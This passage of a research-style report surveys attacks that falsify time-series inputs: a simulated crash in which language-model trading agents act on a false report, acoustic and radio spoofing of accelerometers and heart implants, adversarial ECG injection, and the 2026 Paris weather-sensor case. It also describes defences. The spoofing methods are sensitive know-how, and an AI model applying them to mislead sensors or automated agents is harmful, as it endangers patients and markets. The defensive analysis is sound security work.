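The simulated share is thinly traded, and almost every agent sees the report and follows the same policy. A crash would probably take far more agents if the share were heavily traded or the agents were more varied. The simulation still shows why an ordinary estimate of trading costs can be misleading. A program that sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowered the price by only 2.6%. Four hundred agents, who hold the same number of shares between them, lowered it by 9.6% because their sales all arrived within four minutes.

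Requiring agents to check a second source before acting on news removed their effect entirely. But when the check failed and half of 400 agents accepted the false report, the price still crashed in 88% of runs. A rule that froze new orders after a sudden fall, without waiting for the language model, limited the average fall to 1.1%. Automatic selling at a set loss made the fall worse, because each sale pushed other agents past their own limits.

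## Physical demonstrations and recorded incidents

An attack computed on a data file works in practice only if the attacker can get the altered numbers into a working system. Laboratory tests have shown that sound and radio waves can change what some sensors record, and people have falsified real data series for profit or sabotage. However, there appears to be no documented case outside research of anyone computing changes to a time series to mislead a learned model.

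### Sound and electromagnetic interference

A phone's accelerometer contains a tiny mass on springs. When the phone speeds up, the mass lags behind, and the chip converts its displacement into a number. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Walnut' Attack Uses Sound To Trick Sensors*, sound at the resonant frequency of the mass and springs also displaces the mass, so the chip can register movement while the phone lies still.

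Researchers already knew that sound could disable some gyroscopes. In *WALNUT*, Trippel, Weisse and colleagues showed that an attacker could also use sound to choose the false readings of some accelerometers. The sound makes a small mass inside the accelerometer vibrate much faster than the chip takes readings. If the mass vibrates 5,000 times per second and the chip takes 1,000 readings per second, every reading catches the mass at the same point in its swing, and the output is a constant false acceleration. At 5,001 vibrations per second, that point shifts a little with each reading, and the output is a slow wave that repeats once a second. A good filter would remove the vibration before the chip takes its readings, but many of the chips did not filter it well enough.

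In 2017, Trippel and colleagues tested 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers. They could push the output of 75% of the models off its true value and control the output of 65%. These are percentages of sensor models, so they don't measure how often an attempt would succeed on a moving phone in a noisy street.

Electronics360's *MEMS Accelerometers May Be Vulnerable To Sound Wave Attacks* (2017) describes a demonstration in which a video with added tones made a Samsung Galaxy S5's accelerometer produce a signal that spelled "WALNUT". In another, sound added steps to a Fitbit fitness tracker's count. The researchers also disrupted the steering of a toy car by causing false readings in the phone accelerometer that controlled it.

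A sensor's wiring picks up electromagnetic interference, such as radio waves, as small voltages. A circuit that measures a few thousandths of a volt can't easily separate these from its real signal. In *Ghost Talk*, Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues (2013) measured how susceptible such circuits are and, from one to two metres away, injected false sound into consumer devices with microphones.

The researchers also tested implantable heart devices. A pacemaker holds back its pulse when it senses a natural heartbeat, so interference that resembles heartbeats can stop it from pacing. A defibrillator gives a shock when it senses a dangerously fast rhythm, so interference that resembles one can trigger an unnecessary shock. According to *Ghost Talk*, USSLab's web page on the project, less than 10 watts of interference caused both failures from as far as one to two metres away in open air. The distance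 fell to about 5 cm in salt water, which is closer to conditions in the body.

These experiments show that an attacker can falsify a measurement without breaking into any software. The step counter and the heart devices mostly apply fixed rules, so a false step, for example, only has to resemble a real one. The experiments therefore don't show that an attacker can deliver a computed perturbation.

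### Delivering a computed change

A loudspeaker or transmitter can't set each reading as precisely as FGSM requires, because the signal passes through air, tissue and circuits that weaken, smooth and delay it.

Even a short delay can reverse an attack's effect. For the forecaster that doubles the newest temperature and subtracts the previous one, the best attack lowers the previous reading by 0.5 °C and raises the newest by the same amount, which raises the forecast by 1.5 °C. If the signal arrives one reading late, the reduction falls on the newest reading and the increase has not arrived yet, so the forecast drops by 1 °C. A constant offset is much less sensitive to timing because its effect is the same once it covers the whole input window.

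In *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021), Ono, Sugawara and colleagues tested an attack on a neural network that labels heartbeats one at a time. They computed "adversarial beats", small changes designed to make the network mislabel a heartbeat, and built a signal generator to inject them into the readings of an electrocardiogram sensor. Over two minutes, three to five of 40 attempts (7.5% to 12.5%) changed the diagnosis.

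For comparison, FGSM succeeded in 72% of attempts in the *TSFool* tests on archive data. Those tests used different classifiers and series, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much less often an attack succeeds on live signals than on stored data. Some of the drop probably comes from timing, because the generator has to match its signal to a heartbeat whose exact moment and shape can't be known in advance.

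The attacker in this experiment needs equipment that can feed a signal into the sensor. Someone with that access might do better to play back a recording of another patient's abnormal heartbeat. The network should label that recording abnormal because it is, and the attacker wouldn't need to know anything about the network. The computed attack is useful mainly if a cardiologist will also look at the trace and must not notice the change.

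### Paris temperatures in April 2026

Polymarket is an online prediction market where people bet on events such as the day's highest temperature in Paris. In early April 2026, it settled the Paris temperature bets on readings from the automatic weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport. The station's readings jumped by 4 °C on the evening of 6 April and by 5 °C on the evening of 15 April, and each spike became the highest reading of its day.

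The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* reports that on 15 April the temperature reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and began to fall, then jumped from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes. One trader made more than $21,000 by betting that the day's highest temperature would not be 18 °C. Bets on 6 and 15 April came to about $1.4 million, and each day attracted more than twice the usual volume. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026) report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that a user won $14,000 by betting on 22 °C for 6 April.

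The evidence of tampering is strong but incomplete. Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police. It told DL News that it based the complaint on physical findings on one of its instruments and an analysis of the data. NPR (2026) reports that local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause and that the trader then deleted their account. Forum users have suggested a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer, but nobody has confirmed the method.

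The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit opened an investigation on 4 May. In July, France's gambling regulator still wrote only that weather sensors "may have been hacked" (ANJ, *Promotion of illegal gambling services*, 2026). In the same notice, it announced an order to block Polymarket in France, mainly over the promotion of unlicensed gambling. *France blocks access to Polymarket website* (Kar-Gupta, 2026) reports that the regulator was also concerned about bets that someone could manipulate.

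If someone did heat the sensor, they didn't need a model or a gradient. The bet depended on the day's maximum temperature, which a single high reading can change. An extra 5 °C for half an hour would raise the day's average by only about 0.1 °C. The effect of false readings therefore depends on the calculation that uses them, as well as on their size and duration.

Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who reported the spike, noted that humidity also fell sharply. Heating would explain this, because when air warms from 16.9 to 21.9 °C, its relative humidity falls by about a quarter even if its water vapour content stays the same. Someone who edited the temperature in a file would have to calculate a matching humidity, whereas warming the air around both instruments would change both readings consistently. A check that temperature and humidity agree might therefore have passed these readings, although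 a limit on how fast either can change would probably have caught them.

A second weather station is a better check, because the attacker would have to tamper with that one too. NPR's report compares the readings with those from another Paris sensor, which makes the spike obvious. Erba and Tippenhauer give the example of a security camera in a public place. An intruder can replay old footage, but anyone with another view of the weather and daylight can see that it is wrong.

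On 19 April, Polymarket switched to the station at Le Bourget Airport, replacing one exposed sensor with another. Settling the bets on the median of three stations would have protected them better, since one false reading can't push the median above the higher of the two genuine readings. The problem also affects insurance policies that pay out when a measurement meets a stated condition, without any proof of loss. Hallali was watching the airport station because his company certifies such policies.

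### Earlier cases

The best-known falsified sensor readings come from Stuxnet, malicious software that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran and was discovered in 2010. Ralph Langner's analysis *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) describes a version that recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and replayed them in a loop while it closed valves. The replayed values looked normal to control-room operators and did not trigger the alarm software.

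The join between real and replayed data can reveal a replay. Erba and Tippenhauer point out that the first replayed value has to follow naturally from the last genuine one. A 21-second loop has a join every 21 seconds and repeats the sensor's random noise exactly, which a real sensor almost never does. A simple search for repeated stretches could have found the loop without a learned model.

In markets, the falsified input is often a news report or a trading order. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured the president. US share prices fell by about 1% within minutes and then recovered. Trading programs that scan news probably contributed to the fall, but price data alone don't show which sales came from programs and which came from frightened people.

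The British trader Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty in a US court in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud. He had used a program that placed large sell orders for stock-index futures and kept moving them away from the current price so that nobody would accept them. The program resembles the simulated attack by Goldblum and colleagues, except that it followed a simple rule and didn't use any model's gradients.

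In October 2022, a trader drove up the price of MNGO, a thinly traded cryptocurrency. He used real trades, so the price series was manipulated rather than fabricated. Mango Markets, a lending platform that runs on automatic contracts, took the token's price from the exchanges and let him borrow more than $100 million against his inflated holdings. A jury convicted him in 2024, but a judge overturned the convictions in May 2025.

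| Case | Did someone falsify a series? | Did an automated system act on it? | Did the attacker compute the change against a learned model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris temperatures, 2026 | Probably; under investigation | A fixed rule tied payment to the reading | No sign of it |
| Stuxnet | Yes, sensor readings | Alarm software failed to respond | No |
| Associated Press tweet | No, a news report | Probably | No |
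| Sarao's orders | Yes, apparent supply in the order book | Probably | No |
| Mango Markets | Manipulated by real trades | Yes, it granted the loans | No |

Simple methods were enough in all five cases. Three of the attackers exploited a known rule: a maximum temperature, an alarm that looks for abnormal values, and a loan limit that follows a price. An attacker who knows the rule can work out the necessary false reading with little more than arithmetic. A learned model is harder to exploit this way because its owner usually keeps it private, and even an attacker who knew the model would have to make precise changes to its input.

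Learned models are vulnerable to crude falsification, as the constant offset in the engine tests by Mode and colleagues showed. If an attacker added such an offset to a real engine's readings, the evidence would not reveal whether the attacker knew about adversarial examples.

### Attacks in medical-device records

Medicine has unusually large public records of equipment failures. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of device problems from manufacturers, hospitals and volunteers, and publishes recalls. In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) searched these records for devices that use machine learning and found more than 1,460 adverse events from 2015 to 2024, about 92% of them malfunctions and 7.8% injuries. They relate about 61% of the reported problems to poor or inaccurate inputs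 and readings or to false negative results.

The most common problem was a poor-quality image, with 421 reports. Another 73 reports concerned high readings, 7 concerned low ones, and 295 named no problem, so 61% should not be read as the share that involved a false time series.

None of the 13 most frequent problems in the list is an attack. If someone tampered with a patient's glucose readings to raise them, the hospital would probably report "high readings", as it would for a faulty test strip. Users of the Dario glucose monitor reported high readings that disagreed with other meters or hospital measurements. The disagreement suggests that a reading was wrong, but an investigator would need the meter, the phone and the data that passed between them to find out why.

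Ordinary faults can produce the same input as an attack. The manufacturer of the Dario monitor recalled versions of its Android app, affecting 126,271 units, because the app could record a blood glucose reading twice, creating a false record. In another report, a heart monitor missed an irregular rhythm because of a Bluetooth problem. An attacker who blocked Bluetooth could cause the same failure, and the report might look no different.

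Some recalls mention security. One affected more than 90,000 insulin pump users because of a possible weakness in the pumps' remote controllers. Another covered more than 64,000 pumps because an unauthorised person nearby might connect wirelessly, change the settings and control the insulin. Neither recall records an attacker using the weakness. Someone who can command the pump directly also doesn't need to falsify the patient's glucose readings.

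In an earlier study, Mitra and colleagues judged that 11 of 15 medical devices that use machine learning were open to false data injection. They based this on published attacks against similar models and known weaknesses in connected equipment such as glucose meters and cameras, and did not attack the devices. The result shows that possible entry points are common, but the study did not measure how often attacks would succeed.

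The FDA records probably undercount attacks, because people can report an attack only if they recognise it, and many of the reports come from people who can see a wrong result but not its cause. Mitra and colleagues describe false data injection during use as the hardest kind of attack to detect. The records contain no attack against which to measure the undercount, so its size is unknown, and it could be zero if nobody has attacked these devices.

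The Paris case was much easier to detect. The readings were public, other stations were nearby, money depended on the result, and outsiders were watching closely enough to report the spike. A patient's glucose record usually has none of these protections. Known incidents are therefore likely to overrepresent large, conspicuous changes, and small perturbations designed to escape notice are the least likely to be recorded. To tell an attack from a fault, investigators would need the raw sensor data and a separate measurement from the same time, but a short written malfunction report includes neither.
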